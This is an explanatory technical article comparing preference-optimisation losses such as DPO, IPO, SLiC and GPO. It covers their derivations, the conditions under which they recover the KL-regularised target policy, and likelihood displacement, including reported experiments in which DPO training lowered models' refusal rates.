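# Simplicity and guarantees in preference optimisation losses

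## How preference losses are built, and what it means to recover the target policy

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers use many such choices to make the model give answers of the preferred kind more often. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

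Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using comparisons, takes two steps. Developers first train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes one step and uses a single loss function, the quantity that training reduces. DPO also has a theoretical guarantee that, under ideal conditions, the model that minimises the loss is exactly the model that RLHF aims for.

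Variants of DPO followed quickly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. They include families of losses that contain DPO as one member. Some of these families keep DPO's simplicity but lose the proof, while others keep the proof but need a reward model again, or a sum that is too large to compute. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is necessary, and about how much the proof matters with real data and models.

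### From comparisons to a target policy

Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and this distribution is the model's policy. In the original DPO recipe, the fine-tuned model generates both answers in a pair. It also serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting point that the trained policy should not move too far from.

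Choices between answers are yes-or-no facts, and training needs something smoother. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $y_1$ equal the difference between the two rewards. A difference of zero means an even split, and a difference of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ means that people prefer $y_1$ 80% of the time. Because preferences depend only on this difference, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change them.

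The model also assumes that preference odds multiply. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ at odds of 4 to 1, and $b$ to $c$ at 2 to 1, they must prefer $a$ to $c$ at 8 to 1. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that real preferences need not follow this rule, even when they rank the answers consistently.

Under RLHF, developers estimate the rewards by fitting a reward model $r_\phi$ with the loss

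$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the dataset. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward gaps. They then look for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

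The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. One reason for the penalty is that a learned reward is reliable only for answers similar to those it was fitted on. Another is that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The target policy, $\pi^*$, is the policy that maximises this objective under the true Bradley-Terry reward.

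Both averages in the objective are over answers sampled from the policy, which changes during training. RLHF therefore has to generate text throughout training, usually with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that this procedure keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

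### The derivation of DPO

DPO rests on the fact that the maximisation has a solution on paper. Fix a prompt, divide the objective by $\beta$ and flip its sign, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$ under the policy. Now define the partition function, a normalising sum over all possible answers:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

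With its help the quantity to minimise turns into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to one. An extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

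The formula is exact and, as it stands, useless, because nobody can compute $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

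The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is the margin,

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and for the target policy the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is simply $\sigma(m)$. The last step puts the trainable policy where $\pi^*$ stood and fits it by maximum likelihood, just as the reward model was fitted:

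$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m)\big], \qquad \ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

One gradient step on a pair raises $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ relative to $\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The weight is close to $\beta$ when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a large margin, and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a large margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the $\sigma(-m)$ factor could cause the language model to degenerate.

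### What "simple" and "guaranteed" mean

Simplicity here means only that the loss is tractable. To evaluate a tractable loss on one triple, a program needs just four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and under the reference model. It needs no reward model, no sampling from the policy during training and no normalising sum. Somebody still has to produce and label the answers, but that happens once, before training starts, and developers often reuse a public dataset instead.

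The guarantee, or recovery guarantee, is a proof that the policy that minimises the loss is the target policy. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) rate several losses on much the same two properties, which they call "simplicity" and "optimality", and say that DPO has both.

The theorem in the original DPO paper is about which rewards can be written in terms of a policy. Suppose that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, and treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that every class of equivalent rewards then contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so writing the reward this way excludes no class. The theorem does not establish whether a minimiser of the loss on a given set of comparisons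 is the right policy.

For that, consider a single pair $(a,b)$ and let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer $a$. Define $m$ with $a$ in the preferred place. Averaged over many judgements, the loss on this pair is

$$p\log(1+e^{-m}) + (1-p)\log(1+e^{m}),$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(m) - p$. The minimum therefore lies at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the preference. Wills and colleagues state the same fact in general form and call it, rightly, a standard property of logistic loss. Unpacking the margin gives a formula for the policy:

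$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Everything on the right comes from the reference model and the preference data. Since probabilities must sum to one, only one policy has these ratios between all answers, and that policy is $\pi^*$.

The argument assumes the Bradley-Terry model, because without it there is no reward with which to define the target. It requires three other conditions.

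The policy must be flexible enough to represent the target. The calculation above optimises each margin independently, but a neural network computes all the margins from shared parameters and may be unable to give every pair its best value at once. Rafailov and colleagues derive the target for "a general non-parametric policy class", and Kim and colleagues assume "sufficient model capacity" in their corresponding theorem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep real training from reaching the optimum.

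People must also disagree at least a little about every pair, so that $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, the log-odds are infinite and the loss has no minimum. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and the ratio of $\pi(b)$ to $\pi(a)$ approaches zero. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, exclude this case by assuming bounded rewards. If no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value, $p$ is at most $\sigma(2R)$. This assumption limits the true probabilities, but in a finite dataset most pairs get a single judgement, so the observed frequency is 0 or 1 even when people disagree.

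The compared pairs must also link all the answers to a prompt. The comparisons form a graph in which each answer is a dot and a line joins any two answers that annotators have compared. If the graph is connected, which takes at least $n-1$ lines for $n$ answers, multiplying the probability ratios along its lines gives the ratio between any two answers. If it splits into separate pieces, the data determine the ratios within each piece but not how much probability each piece gets.

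In the Bradley-Terry model, no amount of data can resolve the ranking between items in unconnected groups, according to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). For a finite set of judgements, the requirement is stricter. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives a condition that goes back to Ford in 1957: a unique estimate exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. This condition fails when groups are unconnected, and also when judgements unanimously favour one answer, because no chain of wins can lead to an answer that never loses.

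Items can also be more or less strongly connected. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the estimation error for a pair partly by the "effective resistance" between the two items, a measure from electrical circuits that is low when many short routes join them. A single comparison between two large groups connects them, but it provides very little evidence about their relative standing.

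For language models, the linking condition is the hardest to take literally. A dataset holds only a handful of answers per prompt out of about $10^{470}$ possible ones, and no comparison links the rest to any other answer.

### Three answers and one comparison

A toy example shows what happens when no comparison links one answer to the others. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with reference probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Annotators compare $a$ with $b$, prefer $a$ 80% of the time, and never see $c$. Let $\beta = 1$.

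The reference model assigns $a$ and $b$ equal probability, so the margin reduces to $\log\pi(a) - \log\pi(b)$ and the best margin is $\log 4$. Every policy with $\pi(a)/\pi(b) = 4$ is a minimiser. There are infinitely many such policies, because $c$ can have any probability $t$ below 1 as long as $a$ gets four fifths of the remainder and $b$ gets one fifth.

| Policy (a, b, c) | DPO loss | KL from the reference model |
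|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), the reference model | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.64, 0.16, 0.20) | 0.500 | 0.154 |
| (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) | 0.500 | 1.165 |

Either of the two minimisers in the table could be the target policy. The policy (0.64, 0.16, 0.20) is the target if people would prefer $a$ to $c$ about 62% of the time, and (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) is the target if they would prefer $c$ to $a$ about 96% of the time. Comparing $c$ with either $a$ or $b$ would determine the target. For example, if people were indifferent between $b$ and $c$, the target would be roughly (0.73, 0.18, 0.09).

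This failure occurs because the data contain nothing about $c$. It does not depend on the policy's capacity, on unanimous judgements or on having too few judgements, since the 80% could be exact. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that the DPO solution can be arbitrary on answers that the offline data do not cover. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a policy can be optimal for DPO even if it agrees with the target only on the data.

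The KL column is surprising because the derivation began with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, yet DPO's loss is the same for a policy with a KL divergence of 0.154 from that model as for one with a divergence of 1.165. The original objective averages the penalty over all the responses the policy might generate, but the loss includes it only through the margins of compared pairs. Song and colleagues trace the failures they prove for DPO to this weakness.

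### Likelihood displacement

The policy (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) is also odd because the probability of $a$ fell from 0.4 to 0.08, even though annotators preferred $a$ to $b$ and training reached a perfect loss. The margin requires only that the probability of $b$ fall further, which it did. The probability removed from $a$ and $b$ went to an answer nobody had judged.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Their definition requires only that the log-probability of preferred answers fall while the loss improves. But if a pair's margin has grown and its preferred answer has fallen, its rejected answer must have fallen further, so in practice the term covers cases where both decline.

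Without the link, displacement can happen but does not have to. If the three-answer policy is a table with one adjustable score (a logit) per answer, the gradient raises the score of $a$, lowers that of $b$ by the same amount and leaves that of $c$ unchanged. Gradient descent from the reference model then ends near (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), another minimiser, where the preferred answer has gained probability.

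When answers share parameters, minimising the loss can make the preferred answer less likely. Song and colleagues describe a model with three equally likely answers in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of two features. The features are (1, 0) for the first answer, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. Suppose people prefer the second answer to the first 80% of the time, again with $\beta = 1$. The model can fit that preference only by shifting weight from the first feature to the second, which raises the third answer's score most. The only policy that minimises the loss gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76. The preferred answer has fallen from 0.33 to 0.19, while the third answer, which is not in the data, has risen from 0.33 to 0.76.

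That may be the right result. If reward does rise along the second feature, the third answer is the best of the three, and the model has extrapolated correctly from two mediocre ones. Song and colleagues defend the falling probabilities on these grounds, arguing that when the data lack the best answers, a policy that improves has to take probability away from the answers it was shown. But the loss is equally low when the extrapolation is wrong. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that good answers absent from the comparisons get no explicit gradient signal, so any rise in their probability comes from how the network generalises.

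Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds in a deliberately simple setting. They used DPO to train three small models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B), each on a single prompt with a statement to agree or disagree with, to prefer one single-token answer to another. In every run, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21.

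Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Each run used one prompt and one-token answers, so the drop in the preferred answer's probability cannot come from conflicts between training examples or from the length of the text.

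They attribute this to the geometry of the network's internal representations. The more similar the representations of the two answers are, the more training against the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the preferred one. That probability moves to tokens that lie along the difference between the two representations. "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing, so the difference between them has little to do with refusing or agreeing.

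The effect also appeared when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a test set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs with the most similar answers prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards the preferred answer directly. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the effect on test data too, so it isn't confined to the training pairs.

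The fix that worked best in those experiments changed the data without changing the loss, which raises the question of how much a new loss can do. The definition of the margin does not require $\ell$ to be the logistic curve. A different curve might reach its minimum at a finite margin on unanimous pairs, which DPO's does not. If a model is too small to fit every pair, the curve affects which errors it makes, but so does how often each pair occurs in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a case in which changing those frequencies alone can reverse what DPO learns.

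Missing links seem harder to overcome. The policies (0.64, 0.16, 0.20) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) have the same margin between the first two answers, so every margin loss, whatever its curve, takes the same value on both. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) removes this kind of ambiguity by restoring a fuller penalty term, but computing that term exactly requires a pass over all possible answers, so the method approximates it. It remains open which of the three conditions a better loss can relax, and which can be met only with better data or a more flexible model.

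## The view that any sound classification loss will do

DPO fits the margin by logistic regression, one of many ways to fit a yes-or-no outcome. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, argue that almost any binary classification loss can replace the logistic loss. Their framework, GPO, includes a theorem for every such loss that resembles DPO's guarantee. The theorem is correct but weaker than a guarantee of recovering the target policy, and several well-known losses in the family lead to a different policy.

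### Reward learning as classification

A binary classifier takes an input and returns a number whose sign is its guess and whose size is a kind of confidence. In preference data, the input is a pair of answers and the label records which one the annotator picked. If every answer has a reward, the natural output is the difference between the two rewards.

Ideally the classifier would minimise the share of pairs on which its sign is wrong. That share is a step function, flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. The standard remedy is to choose a curve $\ell$ that is high when the sign is wrong and low when it is right, and train the reward model to minimise $\mathbb{E}[\ell(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))]$. For the policy that is optimal under a reward, the reward gap equals the margin. Tang and colleagues therefore replace the gap with the margin and minimise $\mathbb{E}[\ell(m)]$.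 They require $\ell$ to be convex and to slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by raising the margin.

| Classification loss | $\ell(m)$ | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | DPO |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | SLiC |
| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | IPO |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | none before GPO |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\,1-m)^2$ | none before GPO |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | none before GPO |

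The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, the exponential loss from the AdaBoost algorithm, and the Savage loss from work on tolerating outliers. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss among the convex ones, but it is concave for margins below about −0.69.

Part of this correspondence was already known. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) describes DPO as logistic regression and SLiC as a support vector machine, and builds the version of the hinge loss that includes the reference model. The original method is different. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply the hinge to the policy's own log-probabilities,

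$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the gap they ask for. The reference model does not appear. A second term trains the policy to imitate a good answer to the same prompt, which keeps it near its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory. GPO's hinge loss drops that term and measures the gap relative to the reference model.

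Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC on summaries of Reddit posts. When they trained directly on human comparisons, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. A second version was stable, but it sampled fresh summaries from the fine-tuned model and labelled them with a separate 11-billion-parameter ranking model, so it was no longer tractable in the sense used here. Human raters preferred summaries from this version's 770-million-parameter model to those from a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% of the time. This lead was partly due to length, since the two models did about equally well on summaries of similar length.

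### The ΨPO objective and the derivation of IPO

The squared loss has a separate origin. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, begin with what a policy ought to maximise and derive the loss from that. Their objective, ΨPO, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

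Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the data, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of a preference probability. The algebra that gave the target policy applies again, with a new quantity in the role of the reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}, \qquad g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big].$$

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then $g(y)$ is the reward of $y$ minus the average reward under $\mu$. The average is the same for every answer, so the solution is the usual target.

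Azar and colleagues object that log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. To keep the penalty effective even on unanimous pairs, they want a bounded $\Psi$ and choose the identity, $\Psi(q)=q$. Then $g(y)$ becomes $p(y\succ\mu)$, the chance that $y$ beats an answer drawn at random from $\mu$, and the objective becomes the policy's win rate against $\mu$ minus the KL penalty. This objective does not use the Bradley-Terry model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the approach as optimising preference probabilities directly instead of a proxy reward.

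The objective still needs a tractable loss. Write $m(y,y')$ for the margin with $y$ in the preferred place. The optimal policy satisfies $m(y,y') = p(y\succ\mu) - p(y'\succ\mu)$ for every pair, so it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\big(m(y,y') - p(y\succ\mu) + p(y'\succ\mu)\big)^2\Big].$$

Azar and colleagues prove that it is the only minimiser if $\mu$ covers the same answers as the reference model.

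The win rates in that formula are unknown, and the data contain only a label $I$ for each pair, equal to 1 if the annotator preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues show that $\mathbb{E}[(m(y,y')-I)^2]$ differs from the expression above only by a constant. The label can replace the difference between two win rates, even though its average for a given pair is $p(y\succ y')$, because the margin is a term in $y$ minus a term in $y'$. When one expands the square, each of those terms multiplies the label averaged over all opponents, and the win rate against $\mu$ determines that average. The argument requires the two answers to be independent draws from the same $\mu$.

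Finally, each judgement can serve twice, once in each order, with $I=1$ and then $I=0$:

$$\tfrac12\big[(m-1)^2 + m^2\big] = \big(m-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac14.$$

Dropping the constant leaves the loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pulls the margin of every pair in the dataset towards ½. The GPO version, $(m-1)^2$, is the same loss on a different scale, and using it with $\beta$ gives the same policy as using IPO with $\beta/2$.

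### What the equivalence theorem proves

Tang and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that, for every loss in the family, the policy that minimises $\mathbb{E}[\ell(m)]$ also maximises reward minus the KL penalty, where the reward is whichever one minimises $\mathbb{E}[\ell(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))]$.

The proof is the change of variables from the derivation of DPO, which works for any loss on the reward gap. The reward loss and the policy loss are therefore the same function written in two ways, so minimising one minimises the other. Azar and colleagues had already proved this for the logistic loss, assuming that a minimiser exists but not that the Bradley-Terry model holds.

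The theorem shows that training in one step does no worse than fitting a reward model by the same loss and then optimising the policy perfectly, but it does not specify what that reward is. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two rewards is 1.386. A reward model fitted with the exponential loss puts the gap at 0.693, and by the theorem the policy is optimal for that smaller gap. Changing the loss changes the reward and the policy together, so their agreement does not show that either is right.

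Tang and colleagues give the fitted reward explicitly in only two cases. The logistic loss recovers the Bradley-Terry reward when that model holds, and the squared loss recovers the win rate against $\mu$ (doubled, on their scale) with no assumption about preferences. For other losses, they rely on Bayes consistency, a result from classification theory. If $\ell$ is convex and differentiable and has a negative slope at zero, the best output for a pair has the same sign as $p-\tfrac12$. This holds when the output can be chosen freely for each pair, and they conjecture that some of it carries over when outputs are differences of rewards.

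A classifier only needs to get the sign right, because its task is to identify which answer people prefer. The target policy also depends on how strongly they prefer it.

### A test for recovering the usual target

To find out whether a loss gets the strength right, consider one pair $(a,b)$ again, with $p$ the true probability that people prefer $a$. The average loss is

$$p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m).$$

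At the minimum of a smooth loss its derivative is zero, so $\ell'(-m)/\ell'(m) = p/(1-p)$. The target policy has $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the same as $p/(1-p) = e^m$. A smooth margin loss can therefore recover the target only if

$$\frac{\ell'(-m)}{\ell'(m)} = e^{m} \quad\text{for every } m.$$

For the logistic loss, the ratio is $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)$, which equals $e^m$. The Savage loss passes as well, because its slope is $-2\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)^2$ and the extra factors cancel. The exponential loss gives $e^{2m}$, and the squared loss gives $(1+m)/(1-m)$. The hinge has corners, so its minimum has to be found directly. Solving for the best margin gives these values:

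| Loss | Best margin | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1.386 | 0.201 |
| Savage | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1.386 | 0.201 |
| Exponential | $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.693 | 0.100 |
| Squared (IPO) | $2p-1$ | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Truncated quadratic | $2p-1$ | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 if $p>\tfrac12$ | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The exponential loss fails harmlessly. Its optimal margin is always half the log-odds, so its minimiser is the target policy at twice the stated $\beta$. To get the target policy at $\beta=0.1$, a developer can run the exponential loss at $\beta=0.05$.

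No such correction exists for the squared loss. Its margin is close to half the log-odds when $p$ is near ½, but only 43% of the log-odds at $p=0.8$ and 21% at $p=0.99$. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they do in the usual target, as Azar and colleagues intended.

With more than two answers, the margins also have to be consistent with one another. They are differences, so the margin between $a$ and $c$ must equal the margin between $a$ and $b$ plus the one between $b$ and $c$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up in this way, but the values of $2p-1$ do not. Suppose people prefer $a$ to $b$ at 4 to 1, $b$ to $c$ at 4 to 1, and hence $a$ to $c$ at 16 to 1. The squared loss would fit each pair best with margins of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.88, but the first two add up to 1.2. If the three pairs are equally common, the loss is smallest at margins of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.99. If annotators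 compare $a$ with $b$ far more often than the other pairs, the best margin between $a$ and $b$ is closer to 0.6.

IPO's optimum thus depends on how often each comparison occurs, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives that optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and the sampling distribution. In the same example, DPO fits all three log-odds exactly, so its optimum doesn't depend on the frequencies as long as the comparisons link all the answers.

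The hinge loss discards the most information. Between −1 and 1 the average loss is a straight line with slope $1-2p$, so any majority for $a$, however small, puts the minimum at 1. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, the policy makes $a$ 2.7 times as likely as $b$ whether 55% or 80% of people prefer $a$. The target ratios are 1.2 and 4, so the hinge loss overstates the narrow preference and understates the clear one, and no single value of $\beta$ corrects both.

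The test also shows how many losses do recover the target. A smooth, strictly decreasing loss passes exactly when its slope has the form

$$\ell'(m) = -k(m)\,\sigma(-m), \qquad k(m) = k(-m) > 0.$$

The average loss on a pair then has the derivative $k(m)\,(\sigma(m)-p)$. This is negative below the log-odds and positive above them, so the loss has its only minimum at the log-odds. DPO is the case $k=1$, and the Savage loss has $k(m)=2\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$. Any other positive $k$ that is symmetric about zero gives another tractable loss with the same recovery guarantee under the same conditions. Kim and colleagues derive losses with this guarantee using Bregman divergences. Many losses therefore share DPO's guarantee, but a good record in classification is not enough to ensure it.

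### Proper losses and the need for convexity

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, ask the same question in terms of probability forecasting. A forecaster gives an event probability $q$ and incurs a loss of $s_1(q)$ if the event happens and $s_0(q)$ if it doesn't. The loss is proper if forecasting the true probability $p$ minimises the expected loss, $p\,s_1(q)+(1-p)\,s_0(q)$, and strictly proper if no other forecast does. DPO fits this scheme because it turns the margin into a forecast, $q=\sigma(m)$, with a loss of $-\log q$ when people prefer $a$ and $-\log(1-q)$ when they prefer $b$.

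Zhou and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with any strictly increasing function $F$ that turns a difference in utilities into a choice probability. They also let the probabilities of the two choices add up to less than 1, where the remainder is the chance that the annotator declines to choose. Their main theorem states that for any such $F$ and any strictly decreasing margin loss, some strictly proper loss links the two. They conclude that a developer can choose the margin loss without worrying about how people choose, and that the constraint from the Bradley-Terry model "literally vanishes".

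That conclusion is too strong if the aim is to recover the target. The theorem uses the given margin loss as the loss for one outcome, $s_0(F(m))=\ell(-m)$, and constructs the loss for the other. Training on preference pairs never uses the constructed loss. It uses $\ell(m)$ when $a$ wins and $\ell(-m)$ when $b$ wins, and these match the proper loss only if that loss is symmetric in the two outcomes.

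If $F=\sigma$ and the loss when $b$ wins is $e^{m}$, for example, the construction gives a loss of $-m$, up to a constant, when $a$ wins. The expected loss, $-pm+(1-p)e^{m}$, is lowest when $m$ equals the log-odds, which is 1.386 for $p=0.8$. The exponential preference loss is also $e^{m}$ when $b$ wins, but it is $e^{-m}$ when $a$ wins, so its expected value for the same $p$ is lowest at $m=0.693$.

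A similar gap appears with the fixed offset that the method SimPO subtracts from its equivalent of the margin. Zhou and colleagues also include this offset in their framework. With the logistic loss, an ordinary margin and an offset of 1, the best margin at $p=0.8$ is 2.15. But if the proper loss is symmetric and $F=\sigma$, the best forecast is $q=p$ and the loss passes the ratio test.

Zhou and colleagues have a stronger case that the loss need not be convex. Earlier theory produced convex losses because it tied $F$ to the payment rule. Once the two are independent, Zhou and colleagues' theorem requires only that the margin loss be strictly monotonic. For example, the Savage loss in terms of the forecast is $(1-q)^2$, the squared error of a probability. The average loss on a pair is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, a parabola with its minimum at $q=p$. Plotted against $m$, the same function isn't convex,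 but it still has a single minimum, at the margin where $q=p$. Convexity in $m$ wouldn't make training a network a convex problem anyway, since the margin depends on the parameters in a complicated way.

Dropping convexity changes the weight on badly misranked pairs. DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is about twice as large at a margin of −5 as at zero, while the Savage loss's is about a twentieth as large. The smaller gradient helps if the pair is mislabelled, but if the label is right, the policy may take very long to correct its ranking. The ratio test does not detect this difference, because it concerns only where the minimum is.

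Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small instruction-tuned model, with a non-convex variant of the exponential loss. An automatic judge compared its answers with those of a model trained on the exponential loss. Under three settings of the variant, the model won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of the comparisons, averaged over two runs. These results show that a non-convex loss can train a model, but they are not enough to show that it trains a better one.

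Their theory excludes IPO because the squared loss falls until the margin reaches 1 and then rises again. Zhou and colleagues cite this as a long-known problem in supervised learning, because the loss penalises a model for being correct by too large a margin. Tang and colleagues see this increase as an advantage because it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The two groups disagree about what the loss should do besides rank the answers.

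### The penalty inside a margin loss

None of these losses contains a KL term, so whatever holds the policy near the reference model must come from the shape of $\ell$. Tang and colleagues isolate it by expanding the loss around $m=0$, where training starts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(m)] \approx \ell(0) + \ell'(0)\,\mathbb{E}[m] + \tfrac12\,\ell''(0)\,\mathbb{E}[m^2].$$

Since $\ell'(0)$ is negative, the linear term rewards larger margins and so favours the preferred answers. The quadratic term penalises any nonzero margin and so favours the reference model. Near the start, every smooth loss in the family behaves like the squared loss, with $\beta$ multiplied by $\ell''(0)/|\ell'(0)|$.

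That factor is 1 for the exponential loss and ½ for the logistic and Savage losses. DPO at a given $\beta$ therefore has a weaker penalty and starts out like GPO's squared loss at half that $\beta$. This is why the logistic margin of 0.201 at $p=0.55$ is almost exactly twice the squared-loss margin. The hinge loss is straight at zero and has no quadratic term, so the expansion doesn't show what restrains it.

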